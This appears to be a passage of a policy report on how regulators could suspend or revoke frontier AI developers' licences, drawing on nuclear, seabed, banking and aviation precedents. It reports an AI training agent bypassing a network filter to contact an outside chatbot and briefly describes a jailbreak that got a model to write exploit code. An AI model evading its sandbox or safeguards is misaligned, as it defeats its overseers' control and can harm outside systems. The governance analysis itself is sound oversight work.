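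Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Revoking a frontier developer's licence would surely qualify, so the grounds should be in the statute. But detailed statutory grounds soon become outdated in this field. Mark and Scher also warn that rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI.

Jayapal's scheme raises a further problem because Congress itself would charter companies worth $1 billion or more, and the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. In 2018 an appeals court upheld a law barring federal agencies from using software made by the Russian company Kaspersky, finding that Congress had acted to protect government computers, not to punish the firm. A vote to close an American developer after hearings about its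 misconduct would look much more like punishment. An agency applying general rules would be less open to this challenge.

An international agreement would not remove these limits, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that the Constitution prevails over agreements with other countries. An American court could therefore restore a licence that every other party to the agreement wanted revoked.

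## Suspension and other measures short of revocation

Hearings on a revocation can last for months, but a regulator may need a developer to stop an activity the same day. Most breaches also do not justify ending a licence. Nuclear regulators have lesser measures for such cases, from a warning to suspension, which temporarily stops some or all of the licensed work but leaves the licence in place.

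### The ladder

Suppose inspectors find that a developer's staff have stopped reading alerts from the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The licensing body could respond in five ways, from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | What the licensing body would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Send a written notice of the breach and ask for its cause and remedy | A company can reply politely and change little |
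| Corrective order | Require the company to clear the backlog and hire reviewers by a set date | The regulator has to know which remedy will work |
| Daily fine | Charge the company for every day it misses the deadline | A rich company can afford to pay |
| Limit on one activity | Cut the agents off from the internet until somebody reads the alerts | The company may move the work to something the limit does not cover |
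| Suspension | Stop all use of the agents, or all frontier training | It may hurt customers who did nothing wrong |

The NRC can take all of these measures against a reactor's owner. The owner must reply in writing to a notice of violation, and the NRC can fine it more than $300,000 a day for each continuing violation. If a breach is wilful or public safety requires it, the NRC can make an order take effect immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. It does not have to try milder measures first. An AI regulator should not have to either, because a warning letter would be pointless if a company's agents were already attacking an outside network.

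Fines are a weak penalty for frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fine would be up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Rep. Trahan's office. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million in under eleven minutes. In June Anthropic proposed tying fines to global annual revenue and raising them for repeated violations (Quartz, 2026). Fines would then grow with the company, but a developer that expected a breach to give it a decisive lead might still commit it and pay. In that case, the regulator would need the power to stop the activity.

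### Japan's order at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

A regulator can stop several activities by restricting one that they all depend on. TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, hoped to restart two reactors at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant that had passed Japan's stricter safety review in 2017. In September 2020 a TEPCO employee borrowed a colleague's identity card and walked into the main control room. The regulator later learned that intruder detectors around the site had failed and that TEPCO had not put adequate substitutes in place. In April 2021 it forbade TEPCO to move nuclear fuel at the plant, which prevented the company from loading fuel and therefore from starting a reactor.

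TEPCO kept its licence and its staff, and could continue maintenance and building work. The order would last until inspectors moved the plant from category 4 to category 1 (routine inspection) on the regulator's five-step scale, where 5 is the worst. The regulator kept the order in force in May 2023 because some faults remained, and lifted it on 27 December 2023, after 32 months. The first reactor did not restart until January 2026, because TEPCO also needed the agreement of local politicians.

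An AI licensing body could similarly forbid a developer to start new training runs while letting it serve customers and repair its security. It would need compute records to check compliance, since inspectors can't count training runs as they count fuel assemblies. The Japanese order was also easy to keep in force for so long because the reactors had already been idle for about nine years when it began, and nobody lost electricity they were used to having.

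### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because there was no developer licence to suspend. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

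Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

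At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users worldwide.

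On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

#### What stopped and what did not

Customers lost access to the two newest models but could still use all of Anthropic's others. The weights stayed on Anthropic's own servers. By Anthropic's account, the order did not restrict training, and during those 18 days the company trained a new classifier and compared Fable 5's performance with other models'. Some employees evidently still had access to Fable 5, then.

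The order also covered employees without US citizenship, Fortune (2026) reported the next day. Rozenshtein warned that a control covering such staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The order stopped the sale of the models but left the company free to work on their successors.

#### Reasons and legal basis

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern, and the company received the evidence verbally. The public had to rely on Anthropic's statement and remarks by officials. One official told Axios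 that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

Just Security and Rozenshtein both identify the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under it, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for particular exports, a method it had used to block sales of advanced chips to China. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. Rozenshtein finds this basis plausible but doubts that using a model remotely is an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote access, which suggests that its members did not think existing law went that far. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so no court decided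 the question in its case.

On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria for restoring access. They wanted answers by 26 June, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office.

#### The cost to customers

Customers had no warning. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government, alleging that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly harmed its business. HSF Kramer advises companies to prepare for suddenly losing an AI model they depend on. Developers and their customers may also have to check users' nationality, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect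 this information.

Some of the disruption continued after access returned because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. But the models had been available for only three days when Anthropic withdrew them, so few customers could have rebuilt their work around them. Withdrawing a model that had been in use for a year would have done much more damage.

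#### Was the order justified?

Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and called the order a reluctant last resort. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor vulnerabilities. When it tested other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. If that is right, the order took no capability away from attackers. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but others could easily repeat them. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, agreed that the company's safeguards were extremely strong.

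The government still had a reasonable argument for acting quickly. It could not know over a weekend how far the bypass would extend, and it could lift an unnecessary halt later but could not undo a cyberattack. But this argument supports a narrower order better than the one the government issued. Anthropic solved the problem with a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A regulator with the power to limit one activity could have told Anthropic to send all requests to find vulnerabilities to Opus 4.8 until the fix was ready. Export law controls who may receive a product, so it was poorly suited to limiting a single activity.

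Critics objected mainly to the procedure. Transformer, which accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, complained that officials had acted after release, without formal tests or an agreed threshold. Others suspected the motive, since the Pentagon had banned Anthropic in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to comparable models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar, but argues that, without public rules, a president could secretly favour one company or political party. A published finding would have given outsiders a way to test that suspicion.

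The order also influenced companies it did not cover. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. In October, the administration had still not published its rules for reviewing new models, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

#### A scale for jailbreaks

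Officials and developers had no agreed way to judge the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic has since proposed a scoring method, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

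On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of use, since Anthropic describes it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A licensing body could link such scores to steps on the ladder, much as the NRC links its colours to responses. It would have to set the scores itself, because a company facing suspension would want a low one.

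### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, would replace such improvised measures with a defined power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the training, deployment or internal use of a frontier model if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply in full or only to certain users, purposes or channels, and it could apply only while a named safeguard was missing.

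The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the danger. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too imminent to allow this. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days or a week after the decision on the hearing, whichever came first.

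To continue the restrictions, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only after making a new finding based on the facts at that point. The bill does not limit the number of renewals, so a suspension could continue indefinitely if the danger persisted.

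At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The NRC uses the same phrase for orders that take effect immediately, where it means roughly that trustworthy information would lead a reasonable person to believe the danger exists. This is less than the agency must prove in a revocation hearing, which makes sense for a temporary measure. But the Secretary would choose the hearing officer, and courts could review a provisional order before a final one only on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore be shut down for more than six weeks before a judge considered the evidence.

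The bill would have made the government's task harder in the June case. The danger would have had to meet the bill's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If the danger is that a model helps someone make a cyber weapon, the help must also be "not otherwise publicly available". If weaker public models could do the same thing, as Anthropic's tests indicated, the Secretary could not have made the finding. The Secretary would also have had to send Congress the order within three days and publish the reasons for lifting it, with any necessary redactions.

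The bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But if the Commerce Department cited a lesser danger to national security, the exclusivity clause would arguably not apply, and the developer would have fewer protections even though the order had a weaker justification.

The bill's provisions against evasion are among its best drafted. An order would also bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helped it disobey. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on the model's outputs. Each violation would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day. Wilful violators could also go to prison for up to ten years, which executives would probably fear more than the fine.

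The bill is weak on measures between requiring a report and halting a model. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a developer would have to report a loss of control that harmed nobody, yet the government could halt the model only if it threatened enormous harm. Evaluators of the largest developers could recommend corrective action, and a developer would have seven days to describe its response to an urgent report, but these clauses do not oblige it to follow the recommendations. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment. A licence would fill this gap, because the regulator could limit an activity after any serious breach of a condition without having to predict a catastrophe.

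The quality of an order would also depend on the new office advising the Secretary, though the Secretary could overrule the office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does little to establish it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Homeland Security Secretary, who would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The U.S. House text would require companies to be able to stop a model answering requests, cut off users and shut the system down. It comes closest of any of the bills to a graduated set of measures, because the department would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or switching customers to an earlier version.

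After a covered incident, the Secretary could order any proportionate action. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours. An answer would be due within five days, and the request would count as refused if none came. The order would stay in force during reconsideration, and a federal appeals court could review it. The penalty for ignoring the order could reach $20 million a day, which is only about 15% of the daily revenue of a company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

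This order would have no expiry date, and the bill sets no criteria for lifting it. The Secretary could act only after an incident, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow action beforehand. The Kill Switch Act may not reach models that a company does not offer to others, because it covers systems offered to third parties. It was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

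Anthropic began offering lawmakers a bill of its own after the June order. The bill uses much the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act, and the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order to halt a model, and no other federal agency or official could act alone, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains.

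| Power | Who halts the model | Trigger | Duration | Internal use | How the company can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export order | Commerce Department | Undisclosed | 18 days | Foreign employees only | In court, though Anthropic did not sue |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90 at a time | Yes | Hearing; court after a final order |
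| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | An incident that has happened | No limit | Doubtful | Reconsideration in five days; appeals court |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge | Imminent risk from one of three causes | Presumably for the judge to decide | Probably | Before the judge |

Anthropic has been subject to a Commerce Department order, so it has an obvious interest in making the next one go through a judge. Its idea still has merit, because a judge with life tenure is harder to use against a company the President dislikes. Federal judges can also act within hours in an emergency. But they would depend on experts to explain the danger, and much of the evidence might be secret. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A compromise would let the regulator halt a model for a few days on its own authority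 and require a judge's approval to extend the halt.

### OpenAI's own pauses

In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most valuable work without a legal order. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported that month. Its largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days later, so it could clearly tolerate a delay of a few weeks.

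The September pause was broader. An agent in training had bypassed a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a halt to all other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in September. The company said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

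These pauses are good evidence that a developer can interrupt training at short notice. It can save a partly trained model and continue from there later, so it loses only time. The pauses are weaker evidence about a suspension imposed by a regulator, because OpenAI chose what to stop and when to resume, and its August pause covered only training aimed at deployment. A company under a compulsory order would have a strong incentive to classify work it wanted to continue as something else, so the order would have to define the banned work by compute and by model, not by purpose. Pauses of a few weeks also do not show that a company could withstand one as long as TEPCO's.

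### Conditions for lifting an order

Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would have to state the criteria for its removal and describe any corrective action that would end the danger. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the company met the criteria or the danger had passed, and would have 14 days to answer a company's application. Anthropic had no such protection in June. The department dropped its restrictions after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

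Anthropic's commitments go well beyond the reported bypass. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and significant computing power for testing and research. Some of this extended work already under way, and all of it may be useful. But a company whose main product is switched off is under strong pressure to agree to whatever the regulator asks, and a regulator could use a suspension to obtain concessions unrelated to the danger. The law should therefore limit the conditions for lifting a suspension to those that address the breach that caused it.

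Good conditions are hard to write. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a condition for relaxing a treaty limit on AI training should track the real risk and be easy to verify, but that these aims conflict. Conditions set for a single company have the same problem. "Block this technique in 99% of attempts" is easy to check, but the company could meet it while remaining open to a slightly different technique. "Restore an adequate safety culture" is closer to what matters, but the two sides could argue for years about whether the company had done so. Japan's regulator accepted this difficulty at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa by making the end of the order depend on the overall results of its own inspections.

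A fixed end date avoids the argument, but Finke warns that developers could spend the waiting time preparing to expand as soon as a limit ended. A company suspended for 90 days could likewise collect data and design a larger run to start on day 91. A licensing body could address this by requiring the company to get its approval for the first run after a suspension.

Some dangers have no remedy that a company could offer. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests that states might lift its restrictions only after years of success in AI alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue intended goals. A licensing body that required this of a single company would effectively be revoking its licence, and should follow the revocation procedure.

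### Suspending a company that others depend on

The June order is weak evidence that governments will suspend a major developer without hesitation. The models were three days old and older ones remained available. The Pentagon had already stopped using Anthropic, so the government had less to lose. OpenAI has a contract to provide AI for the Defense Department's classified systems, according to the Center for American Progress. Officials would find it much harder to switch off one of their own suppliers, particularly if hospitals also used its models to write up patient notes or schedule operations.

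Training suspensions avoid most of this problem. A halt to new training, or to the use of unreleased models inside the company, would not interrupt any hospital's service. It would also address the activities in which several of the worst incidents of 2026 began. But it would be harder to verify than a service shutdown, which customers notice within minutes, because only inspectors with access to compute records could confirm that training had stopped.

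If a released model is dangerous, the regulator needs a way to withdraw it safely. The AI Kill Switch Act's fallback to an earlier version is the most practical option in the bills. The licence could require every developer to keep an older, approved model ready for critical customers and to rehearse the switch once a year. The older model would perform worse, but customers such as hospital wards could keep working.

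Falling back on an older model would not help if the whole company were unsafe, for example because intruders controlled its servers, since the older model would run on the same machines. Critical customers would then need a second supplier, which their own regulators could require. If the danger were an agent that attacked the networks it worked on, exempting hospitals from the order would leave it running where an attack could kill people.

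Under an international licence, many of those hospitals would be in other countries. In June the Commerce Department's letter cut off users worldwide, and foreign governments had no formal say. An agreement could require the licensing body to warn other member states before a suspension took effect, or within hours in an emergency, and to treat hospitals in all member states alike.

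## International bodies that already discipline companies

The US government decided on its own to halt two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and the American bills on emergency powers would leave such decisions to it. A licence based on a treaty could let an international body make them. Euratom, the International Seabed Authority and the European Central Bank already have some power to withdraw a company's permission. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has almost none, yet its findings have kept airlines out of foreign markets.

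### Euratom and the Lingen fuel plant

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, dates from 1957 and now has the same members as the EU. The European Commission acts for it, and its inspectors check that companies account properly for their nuclear material. Under Article 83 of the Euratom treaty, the Commission can punish a company that breaks the accounting rules, without going through a national regulator. It has four sanctions, in order of severity:

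- a warning;
- the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance;
- up to four months under the administration of a person or board, whom the Commission and the company's home state choose together;
- the loss of some or all of its nuclear material.

The last sanction would stop a fuel factory whatever other licences it held. Its legal basis is also unusual, because Article 86 makes Euratom the owner of enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use, and companies have only a right to use them. The Commission appears never to have imposed it. In 2006, for example, it gave the operator of the British Sellafield site a warning for poor accounting of nuclear material.

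The case that went furthest concerned Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at Lingen in north-west Germany. On 1 August 1990, the European Commission found that the company had exported material without advance notice and had kept inadequate records of changes in its stock (decision reproduced in the legal database LawPlayer). The Commission placed it under administration for four months, but only for matters connected with nuclear safeguards. Germany agreed in a letter of 15 August, and the Commission's decision on the administering board followed within days (European Commission, 1990).

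The company appealed to the European Court of Justice. An appeal suspends an Article 83 sanction unless the Court decides otherwise, so the Commission had to ask for immediate enforcement (European Court of Justice, *Order of the Court*, 1990). The Court issued that order on 7 December, more than four months after the original decision, and did not rule on the case until January 1993. The Lingen plant, now owned by the French company Framatome, still makes fuel.

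Limited administration would be a useful additional measure against AI developers. If a company repeatedly failed to report incidents, a licensing body could put an outsider in charge of reporting for a few months and leave research and sales alone. That would be more intrusive than an order to hire more staff, but much less disruptive than a suspension. The appeal rule would need to change, though, because a four-month measure is of little use if a company can delay it that long by going to court.

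Euratom's direct power is also narrow. Under Article 145 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Commission has to ask the member state to impose a sanction for any breach outside Article 83. Euratom's safeguards do not cover material that a state has set aside for defence.

### The Seabed Authority and The Metals Company

The International Seabed Authority is the closest thing to a treaty body that licenses companies. It controls mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction under the Law of the Sea Convention, which more than 170 states have joined, though the United States has not. A company that wants to explore part of this seabed must sign a contract with the Authority, and a member state must sponsor the company and take responsibility for its compliance.

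The convention makes these contracts hard to end. Under Article 18 of its Annex III, the Authority can suspend or terminate a contractor's rights only if the contractor has committed "serious, persistent and wilful violations" of fundamental terms despite warnings, or has disobeyed a final court ruling. For lesser breaches it can impose fines. Except in an emergency, it cannot enforce any of these penalties until the contractor has had a reasonable opportunity to go to court. The Authority appears never to have terminated a contract on these grounds.

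#### The move to American law

The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm, has two contracts with the International Seabed Authority through its subsidiaries Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining. Each contract covers about 75,000 square kilometres of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*. The contracts allow only exploration. The Authority has been drafting rules for commercial mining since 2014 and has not finished them.

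In March 2025 TMC announced that its American subsidiary would apply for a mining permit under US law, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The Authority's secretary-general replied that any unilateral action would violate international law. The next month President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up such permits under a 1980 US statute. His administration treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, according to a spokeswoman for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the permits (Alberts and Alegría, *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*).

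#### The inquiry and the lawsuit

In July 2025 the Authority's 36-member Council ordered an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their obligations. NORI replied that the decision was unlawful. In March 2026 the Authority's legal and technical commission told NORI that it was one of two contractors requiring attention, and gave it until 31 May to answer questions. NORI sued in June, as did its Tongan sister company.

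The case went to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which had never before heard a dispute between a contractor and the Authority. In its interim ruling of 18 July, the Chamber refused to suspend the inquiry but ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its procedure and questions well enough for NORI to answer them (International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry*, 2026).

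The convention bars the Chamber from reviewing how the Authority uses its discretion, but the Chamber decided that it could still review whether the procedure was fair. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) points out that contractors can now challenge an inquiry before the Authority has made any decision against them. Hong's *Before Exploitation Begins* (2026) reads the orders as leaving the Authority's supervisory role intact. Both are right, but a regulator will work slowly if its inquiries can end up in court before they reach a finding.

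#### What became of the contracts

On 20 July 2026, two days before NORI's contract was due to run out, the Council extended it for five years (International Seabed Authority, 2026). A 1994 agreement that supplements the convention requires the Council to approve an extension if the contractor has tried in good faith to carry out its plan but could not finish preparing to mine for reasons beyond its control, or if mining would not yet be economic. These criteria cover NORI's work on the seabed but not its parent company's actions in Washington. The Authority found that NORI met all of them, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

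Many Council members insisted that the inquiry was a separate procedure, and it remains open. Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against deep-sea mining, complained that the Council had set no clear deadline for it. Greenpeace also argues that a May 2025 revision of NORI's sponsorship agreement with Nauru anticipated mining outside the treaty. Tonga Offshore Mining has also applied for an extension, but Ocean News' *International Seabed Authority’s Legal & Technical Commission Advances Contractor Oversight* does not list its application among the three that the commission considered in July.

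Meanwhile the American application has advanced. TMC's US subsidiary applied in January 2026 for an area of about 65,000 square kilometres, which partly overlaps the seabed covered by its sister companies' contracts, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). In November NOAA postponed its next decision to mid-December. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) described this as a decision on the licence and permit, but The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026) describes it only as a decision on certification, which would confirm that the company has the money, the technical ability and a lawful plan. The chief executive hopes to have the permit itself by late 2027.

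In early December 2026, TMC still has a treaty contract for seabed that it also hopes to mine under American law, and the Authority has imposed no penalty on it. One reason is that the company seeking the American permit did not sign the contract. NORI did, and the Authority would have to show that NORI itself had wilfully broken its obligations. When the Council worked on its draft mining rules in March, it could not agree on several points, including parent company liability. Terminating the contract would also end the Authority's remaining hold on TMC, because a company with an American permit could mine the area anyway.

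The Authority's members have more influence over the firms that work with TMC than over TMC itself. TMC plans to mine with a ship belonging to Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch offshore contractor, and both countries are members of the Authority. The Legal 500 warns that companies that take part in mining under American permits risk legal action in other countries, whose courts may apply the convention. Those countries could also block imports of the metal.

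### The European Central Bank and Trasta Komercbanka

The European Central Bank (ECB) has the strongest power over companies of any of these bodies. Since 2014 only the ECB has been able to grant or withdraw banking authorisations in the euro area, even for small banks that national regulators supervise from day to day. EU law lets it withdraw an authorisation if the bank obtained it through false statements, no longer meets the conditions for it, cannot be relied on to pay its creditors or has seriously broken the rules against money laundering. Most withdrawals are routine and happen because the bank has merged or given up the business.

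The European Central Bank withdrew the authorisation of Trasta Komercbanka, a small bank in Riga, on 3 March 2016. Latvia's regulator had reported serious and long-running breaches, including of the money-laundering rules, and asked the central bank to act. Eleven days after the withdrawal, a Latvian court ordered the bank's liquidation at the regulator's request and put a liquidator in charge.

The liquidator then cancelled the authority of the lawyer the old board had chosen to challenge the ECB. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that the lawyer could continue, because otherwise the bank would have had no effective way to contest the decision. By then the bank had been in liquidation for more than three years, so winning could hardly have revived it. An AI licensing statute should let a company's former managers keep control of the appeal and enough money to pay for it, even if an administrator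 takes over everything else.

A bank that loses its authorisation is usually liquidated because it cannot survive as an ordinary company. It has made long-term loans with money that its depositors can demand at any time. Without an authorisation it may not take deposits, other banks stop lending to it, and its customers rush to withdraw their money. It would have to sell its loans quickly and at a loss, and the first customers to withdraw would be paid at the expense of the last. Many countries therefore wind up the bank, and a guarantee scheme pays each depositor up to €100,000.

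The ECB depends on national courts to liquidate a failing bank. In February 2018 it declared the Latvian bank ABLV and its Luxembourg subsidiary failing or likely to fail. The following month a court in Luxembourg refused to liquidate the subsidiary because it did not think the legal conditions were met.

Losing a licence would not destroy an AI developer the way it can destroy a bank. Its investors could not demand their money back overnight, and its customers would have no reason to leave unless the licensing body made it stop serving them. A revocation order would therefore have to spell out everything the company must stop doing, whereas much of the effect of the ECB withdrawing a bank's licence follows from the nature of banking.

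### ICAO audits

States license airlines, and since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited those states, checking their aviation laws, their inspectors and how they certify airlines. If auditors find that a state is letting airlines fly without meeting the minimum international standards, and that this creates an immediate danger, ICAO raises a "significant safety concern". If the state does not correct the problem within a short time, ICAO publishes the concern, and other states decide what to do.

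In early 2015 ICAO auditors found that Thailand's aviation department had certified airlines without checking them properly. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights even before ICAO published its concern in June. In December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from opening routes to the United States. The restrictions applied to Thai airlines regardless of how careful each one was. Thailand created a new regulator and recertified its international airlines one by one, and ICAO withdrew the concern in October 2017. The United States did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

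ICAO's method worked on Thailand because Thailand's tourist industry needs foreign visitors. Russia was harder to pressure because it has a huge domestic market. After Western sanctions in 2022, Russian airlines kept hundreds of leased foreign aircraft and entered them on the Russian register, although many were still registered abroad. ICAO raised a significant safety concern in June, and China reportedly closed its airspace to the re-registered aircraft, but Russian airlines went on flying at home and to countries that still admitted them.

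The Chicago Convention contains one sanction against an individual airline. Under Article 87, member states agree to keep an airline out of their airspace if ICAO's governing council has decided that it is defying a final ruling in a dispute between states. The council appears never to have used this power. Airlines usually lose access to foreign markets because foreign regulators bar them. In 2020, after Pakistan's aviation minister said that many of the country's pilots had dubious licences, the EU's aviation regulator suspended Pakistan International Airlines' permission to fly to Europe. The suspension lasted more than four years.

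### What a state outside the treaty can undo

Each of these sanctions relies on something that the company needs and somebody else controls.

| Body | What the company needs | Who controls it | How the company or its state can get round the sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | Nuclear material | Euratom as owner; national authorities on the ground | The state can leave the treaty |
| Seabed Authority | Secure rights to an area of seabed | Member states, by recognising the contract | A state outside the treaty can issue its own permit |
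| European Central Bank | Deposits and payments in the euro area | The ECB and national courts | A foreign licence, but only for customers elsewhere |
| ICAO | Flights to other countries | Each country the airline flies to | Domestic flights, and countries that ignore the finding |

Britain took the first of these routes when it left Euratom along with the EU in 2020, though not to protect any company. Its own nuclear regulator took over the inspections from the start of 2021. Britain first needed new agreements with the IAEA and with countries that supplied its nuclear industry, which would have been harder to get if it had left to shelter an offender.

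TMC's route is the most relevant to AI because the company needed only a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty to move its business there, while its sponsoring states remained parties. The United States was unusually welcoming, and other companies have followed. Alberts and Alegría calculate that American claims in the main mining zone now cover about half as much seabed as the Authority has allocated there. A non-party that accepts one company can soon have an industry that depends on staying outside the treaty.

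An AI agreement could make this route less attractive. It could bind the whole corporate group, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would, and treat an application to a non-party for the same work as a breach by every company in the group. It could also bar licence renewal while a compliance inquiry is open, with a short extension in the meantime and a deadline for the inquiry. If the Seabed Authority had had the power to withhold renewal in this way, NORI would have had a reason to help it finish its inquiry.

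The parties could also agree not to supply a company that had moved. That would affect an AI developer sooner than a mining company like TMC, because TMC needs one ship while a developer needs a continuing supply of advanced chips. But the threat would work only if it came from states that make something the company cannot buy elsewhere.

### Direct licensing with the United States and China

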